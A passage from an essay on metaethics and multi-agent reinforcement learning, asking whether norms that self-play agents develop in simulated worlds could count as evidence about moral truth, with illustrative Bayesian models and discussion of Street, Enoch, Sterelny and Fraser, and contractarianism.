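Rival design teams would test the influence of designers' beliefs more directly. One team might expect agents to divide food equally and another might expect a hierarchy, and each would build worlds without directly rewarding the norm it favours. If agents shared equally even in the worlds of the team that expected hierarchy, that team's expectations could not explain the result. If each team got what it expected, the obvious conclusion would be that the design determines which norm emerges. But the method works only where people disagree,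 because it would be hard to recruit a team that sincerely rejects a moral belief nearly everyone shares, such as the belief that torturing the weak for fun is wrong.

People who score the behaviour should not know which team built a world or what the team hoped to find. This takes little effort and protects against wishful scoring, such as a judge calling the same behaviour fair in one team's recordings and timid in another's. The judges would still rely on human ideas of fairness, so any blind spot that humans share could affect the scores.

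### Who chooses the range

One objection is that varying a design choice only moves the designer's influence up a level, because someone still has to choose what to vary and how widely. A designer who randomises the reward still chooses the range of rewards, and one who generates that range automatically still writes the generator.

Despite the regress, some experiments are better than others. Suppose a designer identifies ten choices that might matter, gives each two settings and trains agents in all 1,024 combinations. If the same norm appears every time, then none of those ten choices explains it, alone or together, and a critic would have to identify another choice that does. If the agents had been trained only in a single hand-built orchard, the critic could still attribute the norm to any of the ten.

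The test would also be practical for simple worlds. Training one agent in Wolski and colleagues' study took up to nine hours on one graphics processor. At nine hours per run, eight runs in each of 1,024 worlds would take 100 processors about a month.

Comparing worlds can't test a choice that is the same in all of them. If the rabbits were scenery in all 1,024 worlds, we would learn nothing about the rabbits from the worlds' agreement. Researchers also rarely vary the assumptions that each agent has separate interests and that all learning depends on reward, partly because it is hard to see how to train agents without them.

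Anyone able to design minds can give them whatever ethics they like, and Tennant and colleagues produced four kinds of moral agent by changing a formula. A sceptic can therefore argue that agreement between designed minds reflects only which minds somebody decided to build. But designers who can force an answer may still be able to avoid doing so. Chemists can contaminate a sample at will, yet other chemists trust results that hold up across different laboratories and methods. Chemists, however, have independent ways to check for contamination, whereas we would judge whether designers had kept their own influence out of moral norms partly by whether the norms looked right to us.

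Even if agents cooperated in every run, however the designers varied their choices, they might do so only because cooperation helps agents with very different goals get what they want. The designers' choices would then not explain the cooperation, but the agents still might not be responding to anything moral.

### A company that wants to do without human data

Ineffable Intelligence is making the most ambitious attempt to remove human examples. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, left Google DeepMind to start the company (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). By September 2026 it was worth $5 billion and aimed to build superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing programs, according to Kahn (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

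Sequoia, one of Ineffable Intelligence's investors, describes the company's plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The system would learn everything from its own experience, without imitation or pre-training, "in a world built to teach it". The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* traces the idea to a 2025 paper in which Silver and Richard Sutton envision agents that keep learning for months or years and use simulations to predict the results of their actions.

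A system like this could be a much better candidate for a moral reasoner than an agent that collects apples. Campolo's free agents would need reasoning to be an advantage, and it would be one in a world rich enough to require long-term planning and an understanding of other minds. The system might also develop arguments that people could examine on their merits.

The independence problem would remain, because somebody builds the simulated world the system learns from and decides what it should achieve there. If engineers made the simulation realistic by training it on recordings of people, an agent that had never read any ethics could still learn from simulated people who thank, blame and forgive each other.

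In such a world, researchers would learn most from how capable agents treat much weaker ones. Nearly all the cooperation in the experiments so far comes from agents that can retaliate, withhold help or damage a reputation. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents left most of the river-cleaning to partners that could not influence them in return. If strong agents spared weak ones that had nothing to offer and no way to retaliate, self-interest would be a poor explanation. Researchers would then have to check that the kindness had not carried over from dealings with equals, and that nobody had rewarded it.

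A company also has good reasons to change the training in ways that spoil this evidence. If its agents mistreated weaker beings, it ought to adjust the training until they stopped. That would make the agents safer, but their kindness would then reflect the company's standards for release and would not be evidence of independent moral reasoning.

### Emergent Machine Ethics

A group of mostly Japanese researchers wants to establish a field called Emergent Machine Ethics to study such norms. *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* defines the field as the study of ethics that arises by itself from interactions among diverse intelligences. One part of the programme is meant to explain how ethics emerges and under what conditions different systems converge or diverge. Another part deals with how to evaluate the resulting ethics.

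The workshop took place in Singapore in January 2026, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that reviewers accepted 11 of 23 submissions. The programme included both this approach and formal methods, in which people specify ethical requirements and verify that a system meets them.

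Asking when norms converge and when they diverge is the right question. A theory that predicted the answer before the training runs would be more convincing than any number of demonstrations, but so far Emergent Machine Ethics is mainly a framework. Its two aims are also in tension. The workshop report describes the study of how ethics emerges as value-neutral, but Yamakawa and colleagues also want to ensure "beneficial outcomes" and to understand AI societies that people can guide. If researchers guide a society towards good behaviour, they cannot cite that behaviour as independent evidence.

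The framework also starts from principles assumed to be common to biological and artificial life, including self-preservation, replication and competition for limited resources. A simulation built on these principles would put its agents under many of the pressures that shaped humans. Any agreement with human norms might come from that shared starting point.

Elizaveta Tennant, who trained agents with rewards based on ethical theories, gave one of the invited talks. According to Yamakawa and colleagues, Tennant argued that learning alone is not enough for machine morality, because a system may imitate moral behaviour without understanding what is at stake. Tennant proposed combining learning with formal rules. This is a reasonable compromise for building trustworthy systems, though the rules would have to come from people.

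### Simulated evolution

Simulated evolution seems to avoid reward design altogether. Researchers would specify physical laws, bodies and a way to reproduce, run the simulation for millions of generations, and see what morality, if any, appears.

Selection favours beliefs that lead to more surviving offspring, whether or not they are true. If one agent in 10,000 holds a moral belief that gives it 1% more surviving children than the others, and the children inherit that belief, about two-thirds of the population will hold it after 1,000 generations. The calculation is the same whether the belief is a duty to help strangers or a duty to drive them away. Over enough generations, selection might even favour agents that regard having as many descendants as possible as the highest good, but few people would accept the agents' agreement as proof that they are right.

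Human history gives some reason to doubt that last step. Evolution shaped people too, but few moral traditions hold that people should maximise their descendants. Our ancestors did well by making tools, keeping friends and raising children, and they evolved feelings suited to those activities rather than an explicit goal of reproducing. Simulated agents might likewise evolve sympathy or a sense of fairness. The comparison may not hold indefinitely, because reliable contraception is recent and a desire for many children could still spread.

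But if human morality depends on how our ancestors lived, a simulated world with small bands, helpless infants and shared hunting might well produce something like it, because it repeats those conditions. Agreement with human morality would be more impressive in a very different world, but also less likely. Designers could move gradually from the first kind of world to the second to see which conditions a norm depends on. If agents that lay thousands of eggs and never meet their young still came to think that the strong should protect the weak, parental care could not be the explanation. If that norm disappeared as soon as infants could look after themselves, we would have learned that it came from their dependence, and its earlier agreement with ours would count for less.

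## How much agreement with human morality would prove

Suppose agents in a simulated orchard never see human text, earn reward only for apples, and still learn to share with agents that have none. The researchers who built the orchard already believed that sharing with the hungry is right. The result should make them more confident only if the agents were more likely to learn to share if sharing is right than if it isn't.

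### An illustrative model

The model below shows how these two probabilities combine. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The designers believe some moral claim. The agents "affirm" it if they behave in the way that the researchers decided in advance to count as support, and otherwise they "deny" it. The leak, $L$, is the probability that design choices alone make the agents affirm the claim, whether or not it is true. If the design leaves the matter open, the agents affirm the claim with probability $a$ if it is true and $b$ if it is false. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

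$$\frac{P(\text{affirm} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{affirm} \mid \text{false})} = \frac{L + (1-L)\,a}{L + (1-L)\,b}$$

Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the results are:

| Leak | Agents affirm if true | Agents affirm if false | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 50% becomes |
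|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | about 1.07 | about 52% |

When the design leaves the agents free to judge for themselves, they judge equally well in all three rows. But with a leak of 0.9, they would affirm the claim 92% of the time even if it were false, so their agreement is very weak evidence that it is true. About 22 such results, from designs with unrelated leaks, would provide as much evidence as one result from a design with no leak.

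Nobody knows $L$. It must be close to 1 for Tennant and colleagues' kindness agent, which was rewarded for cooperating. It is probably lower for agents rewarded only for apples. But designers raise it if they adjust the world until they like the result, or publish only the runs they like.

### Ten runs out of ten

Repeating the experiment helps less than we might expect, because every run of the same design has the same leak. If $n$ runs all affirm the claim, the ratio is

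$$\frac{L + (1-L)\,a^n}{L + (1-L)\,b^n}$$

If the probability of a leak is 0.5, this ratio is 1.5 for one run and 1.58 for two, but it falls to 1.11 for ten and 1.01 for twenty. Agents that are right 80% of the time would get the right answer in all ten separate runs only about 11% of the time. A leak produces ten matching answers every time, so perfect agreement mostly suggests a leak.

Eight runs out of ten would be much better evidence. In this model a leak never allows a denial, so the two dissenting runs show that no leak occurred, and the ratio is $4^6$, or 4,096. That figure is far too high for a real experiment, since real leaks usually influence the outcome without determining it, and runs in the same world tend to make the same mistakes. Still, a few dissenting runs can make the majority more believable.

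### When the agents disagree with their designers

The same reasoning applies to a single denial. The agents can deny the claim only if the leak did not operate, so the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-L)(1-a)}{(1-L)(1-b)} = \frac{1-a}{1-b} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.25$$

The leak cancels out, so a prior of 50% falls to 20% at any value of $L$ below 1. Similarly, a jury learns little when a mother testifies that her son was at home during a burglary, because she might have said so anyway, but her loyalty can't explain testimony that he was out.

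But denials become rare as the leak grows. Someone who starts at 50% has a 50% chance of seeing one without a leak and a 5% chance with a leak of 0.9.

This only works if every leak pushes towards the designers' beliefs. As Spronck and Berendsen's society of thieves shows, a designer can also push the agents the other way by accident. A designer who worries about bias might overcorrect, and one who wants attention might prefer a shocking result. Let $M$ be the probability that the design forces a denial. The ratio for a denial is then

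$$\frac{M + (1-L-M)(1-a)}{M + (1-L-M)(1-b)}$$

With $L = 0.5$ and $M = 0.4$, this is 0.875, so a prior of 50% falls only to about 47%. Incompetence can have the same effect. If Rosen and colleagues' agent ignored a lever because it was heading for its goal, its behavior is not evidence about whether anyone should pull the lever.

### Reward and truth

In the model so far, $a$ is larger than $b$, meaning that the agents are more likely to affirm a moral claim if it is true. This kind of assumption is reasonable in Go, where bad moves lose games, but it may be false in an orchard. If training selects only for what earns reward, and moral truth has no effect on reward, then $a = b$. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every value of $L$, so a prior of 50% stays at 50% whether or not the agents agree with us, even if the designers have removed every trace of their own beliefs.

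Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this kind of problem with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but the pill would have worked just as well if it were false, so you no longer have a reason to hold it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* similarly describes evolutionary explanations of morality as "truth-indifferent", because holding a moral belief seems to benefit people whether or not it is true.

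Köster and colleagues trained agents with two taboos, one against eating a poisonous berry and one against eating a harmless berry. Anyone who used the agents to find out which berry was harmful would have got the same answer for both, which comes close to showing that the agents' taboos are not a reliable guide to harm.

Kim Sterelny suggests a way to test for this in *Morality's Dark Past*. Some theories hold that people make moral judgements to advertise themselves as trustworthy partners. If so, changing what people need to advertise without changing the moral facts would change their moral judgements. Designers can do this much more easily with agents than with people. They could change whether stripping a tree benefits the agent while keeping the harm the same, then change whether it harms anyone while keeping the benefit the same. An agent that tracks harm would respond to the second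 change, while one that tracks advantage would respond only to the first.

(Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, which makes it odd to ask what agents would do if cruelty were permissible. The model doesn't need such a world. We can be unsure whether a claim is true and ask how strongly the agents' verdict should be tied to the answer, as we can with an unproved theorem.)

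### Street's dilemma

Human beings have long faced this problem. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Animals that felt drawn to danger or wanted to attack their young left few descendants. People in most cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, should return good treatment, and have reason to shun or punish those who do deliberate harm. These are the attitudes we would expect selection to favour. Street adds that the influence is indirect, because selection shaped basic tendencies that we share with other animals, and culture and reflection then modified them.

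A moral realist in the strong sense therefore has to explain how natural selection relates to independent moral truths, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

If selection's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, our values could match that truth only by luck. A realist could reply that we can correct our values by thinking carefully. Street answers that moral reflection always judges some of our values by others, so if selection distorted our original values, the ones we use to correct them are distorted too.

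If there is a relation, the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival, the adaptive link account, is that a judgement such as "I should help those who help me" spread because it led people to act in ways that left more descendants. It worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street thinks the rival wins because it:

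- does without moral truths, so it assumes less;
- makes it clear why the judgement was useful;
- explains tendencies that many of us now think mistaken, such as favouring our own group over outsiders.

The dilemma applies to self-play agents if we replace natural selection with reward. A realist who thinks reward is unrelated to moral truth has to treat the agents' agreement with us as luck. A realist who thinks the two are related has to say that the agents learned to share because sharing is right and recognising this got them more apples. But anyone with the program, its starting parameters and its random numbers could reproduce the whole training run without mentioning right or wrong.

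In one way, the argument is stronger for agents than for people. Street admits that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative, but researchers can find out what shaped their agents by reading the reward function.

If Street is right, a realist should already doubt human moral beliefs, and might hope that agreement from the agents would restore some confidence. Agreement about reciprocity would not be independent support, because reciprocity benefits both people and agents that meet repeatedly. Both would come to favour it even if it had no moral importance, so its benefits are a hidden common cause of their agreement.

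More thoughtful agents would not automatically avoid this problem. Campolo's free agent could revise its initial values, but by Street's argument it would have to judge them by other values that came from the same source. It might also discover that they share a source. Dale and Saad point out that an advanced AI could follow a debunking argument and change its values in response, and they doubt that designers could reliably prevent this. An agent that asked whether its sense of fairness was only a product of its reward would be reasoning well about morality, but it would still need some way to decide what to believe instead.

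### Enoch's reply

David Enoch defends realism in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He accepts that realists must explain why our beliefs about what we ought to do are correlated with independent truths, and he offers what philosophers call a pre-established harmony. Two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other, because one clockmaker set both. Enoch's explanation has roughly three steps:

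1. Survival, or something close to it, is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection pushes creatures towards values that help them survive.
3. Creatures shaped by selection will therefore tend to value things that really are good.

Selection does not have to detect goodness for this to work. It only has to aim at something that happens to be good.

Critics object that the first step is itself a moral belief, and that Enoch assumes it is true to show that our moral beliefs are reliable. His defenders can answer that we do the same when we use eyesight to learn how eyes work. This seems a fair answer to someone asking whether realism is coherent, but it is less useful to someone who doubts the first step and wants new evidence.

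Applying Enoch's argument to self-play agents would first require assuming that whatever the training rewards is at least somewhat good. But a designer chooses the reward, whereas nobody chose survival as the aim of natural selection. The designer could reverse the match between the agents' values and what is good by adding a minus sign to the reward. If the agents value good things because the designer judged those things to be good and rewarded them, then the designer is responsible for the match, and Enoch's third factor is a route by which human moral judgment enters the training.

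The harmony would also be very loose. Suppose it is good for a hungry creature to eat. Agents can get food by sharing it, stealing it or guarding a tree with a beam, and we can't infer which of these is right from the fact that eating is good.

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) answers Street differently. He argues that realists can accept one side of her dilemma if a normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. Evolutionary theory would then add nothing to the doubts realists already had. Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't give us a new source of evidence, because which case applies depends on whether the claim is true, and we hoped the agents would help us find that out.

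### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

This assumes that moral truth makes no difference to who does well. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, argue that part of morality does make a difference. In their view, moral facts are facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it. A true moral maxim belongs to a set of norms that would help a group gain from cooperation and share the gains fairly enough to keep almost everyone willing to take part. Whether a norm helps in this way doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

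On this view, $a$ can be larger than $b$. If "don't be cruel" is true because cruelty damages cooperation, then people who live with the damage have some chance of noticing. Sterelny and Fraser compare moral beliefs to ancient astronomy. Ancient astronomers thought the Sun was a planet, but they knew the sky well enough to navigate and keep a calendar, and they would have noticed if the seasons had followed a different pattern. Beliefs about witches had no such connection to the world. Burning witches did not prevent crop failure, and a community could have believed in alien zombies instead of the devil and been no worse off.

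Sterelny and Fraser claim that morality succeeds only in part. Norms also coordinate behaviour and mark who belongs to a group, and once a norm is in place, people have reason to follow it even if it harms cooperation. The groups in Vinitsky and colleagues' study were in this position when they kept enforcing the planting of blue berries.

Sterelny and Fraser suggest three ways people come to hold true norms. We learn from our emotional responses to how our actions affect others, we watch how life goes for people with different norms, and groups with better norms tend to outcompete groups with worse ones. Agents rewarded only for their own apples have no built-in sympathy, and so far they have rarely met or competed with groups that follow other norms. So even if Sterelny and Fraser are right, today's agents are poorly placed to track moral facts. But designers could add competing groups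 and visible differences between them without telling the agents which norms to adopt.

This view also changes what counts as contamination. If moral facts are facts about how creatures can live together under conditions such as scarcity and family life, copying those conditions accurately from the human world is no more suspicious than giving AlphaGo Zero the correct rules of Go. This holds even if the agents agree with us because of the shared conditions, which earlier looked like a hidden common cause. The danger is copying the conditions inaccurately. Sterelny and Fraser think the best norms depend on a group's size, diversity and way of life, so a norm that works for five agents in an orchard may not work in a city.

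Sterelny and Fraser conjecture that if stable cooperation had required wide support for cruel punishment, we would respond differently to cruelty. Researchers could test this by building worlds where only very harsh punishment deters free-riders and seeing whether tolerance of cruelty spreads. If it did, the result would support the theory's account of where moral attitudes come from, but many readers would also take it as evidence that the theory's account of what is right is missing something.

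Naturalists identify moral facts with natural ones. Street replies that even if we can explain how creatures learned which norms support cooperation, we still need to know why supporting cooperation is what makes a norm morally right, and a realist has to explain how we could have discovered that. Training runs can show that a norm keeps a group together, but they don't answer these questions. A critic who thinks that some stable and profitable societies are unjust can accept every result and still deny that the norm is right.

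### Morality as a bargain

Another tradition, contractarianism, would treat the behavior of self-interested learners as evidence about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians hold that moral norms get their force from mutual agreement between people who are mainly self-interested. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the most complete modern version, David Gauthier argues that in a world full of social dilemmas, it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements with others who do the same, because such people can trust each other and share the benefits.

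Gauthier also proposed a rule for dividing those benefits. In a later form, it compares what each party gains from cooperation with the most it could have gained:

$$\text{proportionate gain} = \frac{\text{payoff} - \text{payoff without any benefit from cooperation}}{\text{largest possible payoff} - \text{payoff without any benefit from cooperation}}$$

The parties should choose the outcome that makes the smallest of these proportions as large as possible. Suppose a green agent and a yellow agent can collect ten apples together, but neither can collect any alone. Equal division gives each a proportionate gain of one half, and any other division gives one of them less. If the green agent can collect four apples alone, cooperation adds only six. The green agent should then get 4 + 3 = 7 apples and the yellow agent 3.

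This is the same unequal split that O'Connor's coloured agents could learn, but for Gauthier it matters how the green agent got its four apples. He requires that nobody enters the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off. If the green agent got its apples by shooting the yellow one, they would not count as part of what it brings to the bargain.

For a contractarian, then, selecting for advantage doesn't distort the result, because morality is about what benefits everyone who takes part. The behavior of agents with no affection for each other would be suitable evidence. If they reliably settled on equal shares from a fair starting point, this would support the claim that rational bargainers would accept equal shares.

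Training can settle on an unfair bargain, such as extortion. A designer could remove threats and start the agents in equal positions, but the encyclopedia describes a problem with this approach that contractarians also face. If they put moral limits on the starting position, the agreement may not explain those limits. If they don't, the agreement may distribute benefits, in John Rawls's phrase, "to each according to his threat advantage".

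### If there are no independent moral facts

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes. Frank and Klincewicz (2016) explain in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* that a realist can hope for a "moral microscope", a machine that detects moral facts we have missed. For an anti-realist, they say, there are no such facts to detect, and a machine can at most do what we do when we form moral judgements.

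Agents that agreed with us would therefore not confirm our morality the way a second witness confirms the first one's account. On Street's own view, what someone has reason to do depends on that person's values, including what those values would support after reflection. Agents with different values might reach different conclusions without anyone being mistaken. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette. Nobody thinks the history of table manners casts doubt on them, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are.

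An anti-realist could still learn something from agreement. If agents with very different bodies and memories all came to value keeping promises, that value would not depend on the peculiarities of human psychology. Knowing this might be useful to anyone who has to live with such agents, but it wouldn't make breaking promises any more wrong.

A moral realist who had a machine for detecting moral facts would also need to check that it works. Frank and Klincewicz say that we could assess its answers only against our other values and judgements. Getting easy cases right, such as torture for fun, would not by itself show that we could trust it on hard ones. Designers are most likely to agree on the easy cases, so a leak of their views into the training would also make the machine pass them.

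| View of ethics | What agreement could show | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism: moral facts are independent of attitudes and cause nothing | Almost nothing, if reward alone explains the agents' behaviour | A reason to think that reward and moral truth go together |
| Cooperation-based naturalism: moral facts are partly facts about what supports cooperation | That a norm supports cooperation in worlds like ours | Accurate worlds, and norms that are more than local habits |
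| Contractarianism: morality is what self-interested agents would agree to | That a norm benefits everyone who takes part | A fair start, without threats |
| Anti-realism: there are no attitude-independent moral facts | That different minds can share a value | No further condition would make it evidence of independent moral truth |

Most people aren't certain which of these views is correct, and this weakens the evidence further. Suppose someone gives 25% of their confidence to views on which the agents track moral truth, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, and 75% to views on which the agents affirm the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. The weighted averages are $a = 0.575$ and $b = 0.425$. Agreement then raises a prior of 50% to 57.5% without a leak, but only to 52.5% with a leak of 0.5.

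### Beings that cannot hit back

Moral concern and self-interest would both lead agents to treat their equals fairly, so fair treatment between equals isn't evidence for one over the other. The two motives predict different treatment of beings that can't reward or punish anyone.

The philosopher David Hume imagined such beings in the eighteenth century. As *Hume on Resentment* recounts, they would be rational and live among us, but be too weak in body and mind to resist anything we did. Hume concluded that only our kindness would restrain us, and that we would have no real society with them because society requires a degree of equality.

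Gauthier's theory has the same problem. A being that contributes nothing and threatens nobody adds nothing to the benefits of cooperation. If it also gets nothing alone, its largest possible payoff and its payoff without cooperation are both zero, so its proportionate gain is zero divided by zero and it has no place in the bargain. According to the encyclopedia, contractarianism makes it irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals, because doing so brings no mutual advantage. Eggers, in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism*, describes the common complaint that contractarians can't give proper moral status to children, disabled people, future generations or animals.

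Contractarians have several replies, each describing a way that a selfish agent could come to treat the weak well. An experiment would have to rule out all of these ways.

The weak may turn out to be useful. Many disabled people already contribute, or could with suitable support, so including them benefits others. In the orchard, the designers would have to make sure the weak beings don't help the apples grow.

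Strong people may have a self-interested reason to protect the weak, because they could become weak themselves. Healthy people, for example, might join an insurance scheme that guarantees decent care to anyone who needs it. Agents that sometimes play the weak role would have a similar reason to support a norm of protection, so a test would have to keep the roles fixed to rule this reason out.

An agent might spare the weak to impress stronger agents that may be watching. Sterelny and Fraser point out that people want partners with a good reputation, and that the most reliable way to get such a reputation is often to deserve it. To rule out this motive, the encounters would have to take place where no other agent could see them or learn of them.

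Finally, the weak may be protected because someone powerful cares about them. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she treats his dog Rosko as having moral standing of its own. This protects Rosko but not a stray dog. *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (Cohen, 2016) argues that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics and Gauthier himself sometimes suggest, and can require decent treatment of many animals. That may save the theory from its harshest conclusions. An experiment should rule out this kind of indirect protection by making sure that no agent owns the rabbits.

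### The test and its outcomes

To run the test, designers could give the rabbits in the orchard their own score, so that the simulation records what harms them. A rabbit has a small store of food and can't fight, flee, help or complain. An agent that takes the food gains one apple, and the rabbit loses five points. The agents can see this loss, because otherwise they might do harm out of ignorance. The designers then raise the gain from one apple to ten and record when the agents start taking the food. They also repeat the test with victims that can retaliate.

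| What the agents do | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Treat equals fairly and rob the rabbits | Their fairness depends on power | Whether robbing the weak is wrong |
| Spare the rabbits only when others can see or the roles may change | Their kindness is insurance or advertising | Whether they would spare anyone in private |
| Spare the rabbits at first but rob them after more training | Kindness carried over from dealings with equals | Whether a different learner would keep it |
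| Keep sparing them in private, at rising cost and after more training | Something other than advantage guides them | Whether the designers put it there, and whether it tracks moral truth |

The results so far look more like the first row. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents left most of the work to partners that could not influence them, and the only armed agent in Perolat and colleagues' orchard kept its territory to itself. Although neither experiment met all the conditions of this test, both give little reason to expect kindness.

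Agents that learn only from apples would rob defenceless rabbits whether or not it was wrong, so $a = b$ and the likelihood ratio is 1. Treating the robbery as a denial with a ratio of 0.25 would wrongly make it strong evidence that we owe the weak nothing. The robbery would show what is advantageous. Someone who follows Gauthier might conclude that morality doesn't extend to the defenceless, while someone who thinks that the weak have moral claims would conclude that advantage can't account for all of morality.

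### Kindness as a by-product

Kindness to the rabbits would be more surprising, but it could still be a by-product of training. An agent's policy network generalises from the situations it encountered in training. If the agent has learned not to fire at other agents because they fire back, it may also spare a rabbit because the rabbit looks a little like an agent.

Something similar may be true of people. Sterelny and Fraser call our moral commitments "ballistic", a word they borrow from Daniel Dennett. We don't recalculate our interests each time we feel sympathy or guilt, just as a cannonball doesn't change course after firing. Such commitments usually benefited our ancestors, so we keep them even when they don't benefit us. Tenderness towards a stranger's baby, or a rabbit, might be an example.

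Agents that learn purely from their own reward will either fail the test or pass it in a way that proves little, depending on when the rabbits appear. If the rabbits are present during training, the agents discover that robbing them increases reward, and the learning algorithm removes any kindness that loses apples. If the rabbits appear only after training, kindness can survive, but it may be only a habit learned from dealing with equals.

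Researchers could narrow the possibilities by changing the rabbits' appearance so that they look nothing like agents. They could also make an agent rob a rabbit once, as Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, to test whether it had spared rabbits only because it had never learned that robbing them brings a reward. If the agent went back to sparing rabbits with further training, the habit explanation would be much weaker.

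A second set of invented numbers shows why these checks matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agents care about others' interests for their own sake, and that agents that care would spare the rabbits 80% of the time. If agents that don't care would spare them 40% of the time out of habit, seeing the rabbits spared raises the probability that the agents care from 5% to only about 10%. If the checks reduce that 40% to 5%, the probability rises to about 46%. Even then, the evidence is about what motivates the agents, not whether they are right to care. The caring could also have come from the design, as it did for Hughes and colleagues' inequality-averse agents.

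Some philosophers would give more weight to kindness that brings no advantage. Dale and Saad cite an argument by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that evolutionary explanations cast doubt on selfish values but not on universal benevolence. It's easy to see why natural selection would make us favour ourselves, but harder to see why it would make us care equally about everyone, so perhaps we came to that view by reasoning. Agents that spared the weak when their reward never favoured doing so might have reasoned their way there too. But a value that brings no advantage can still be wrong. A random error in the network could have made the agents kind to rabbits, and it could as easily have made them cruel to rabbits for no gain. The argument would be much stronger if an agent could give reasons for sparing the rabbits, and if those reasons also led it to spare other weak beings that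 looked and behaved quite differently.
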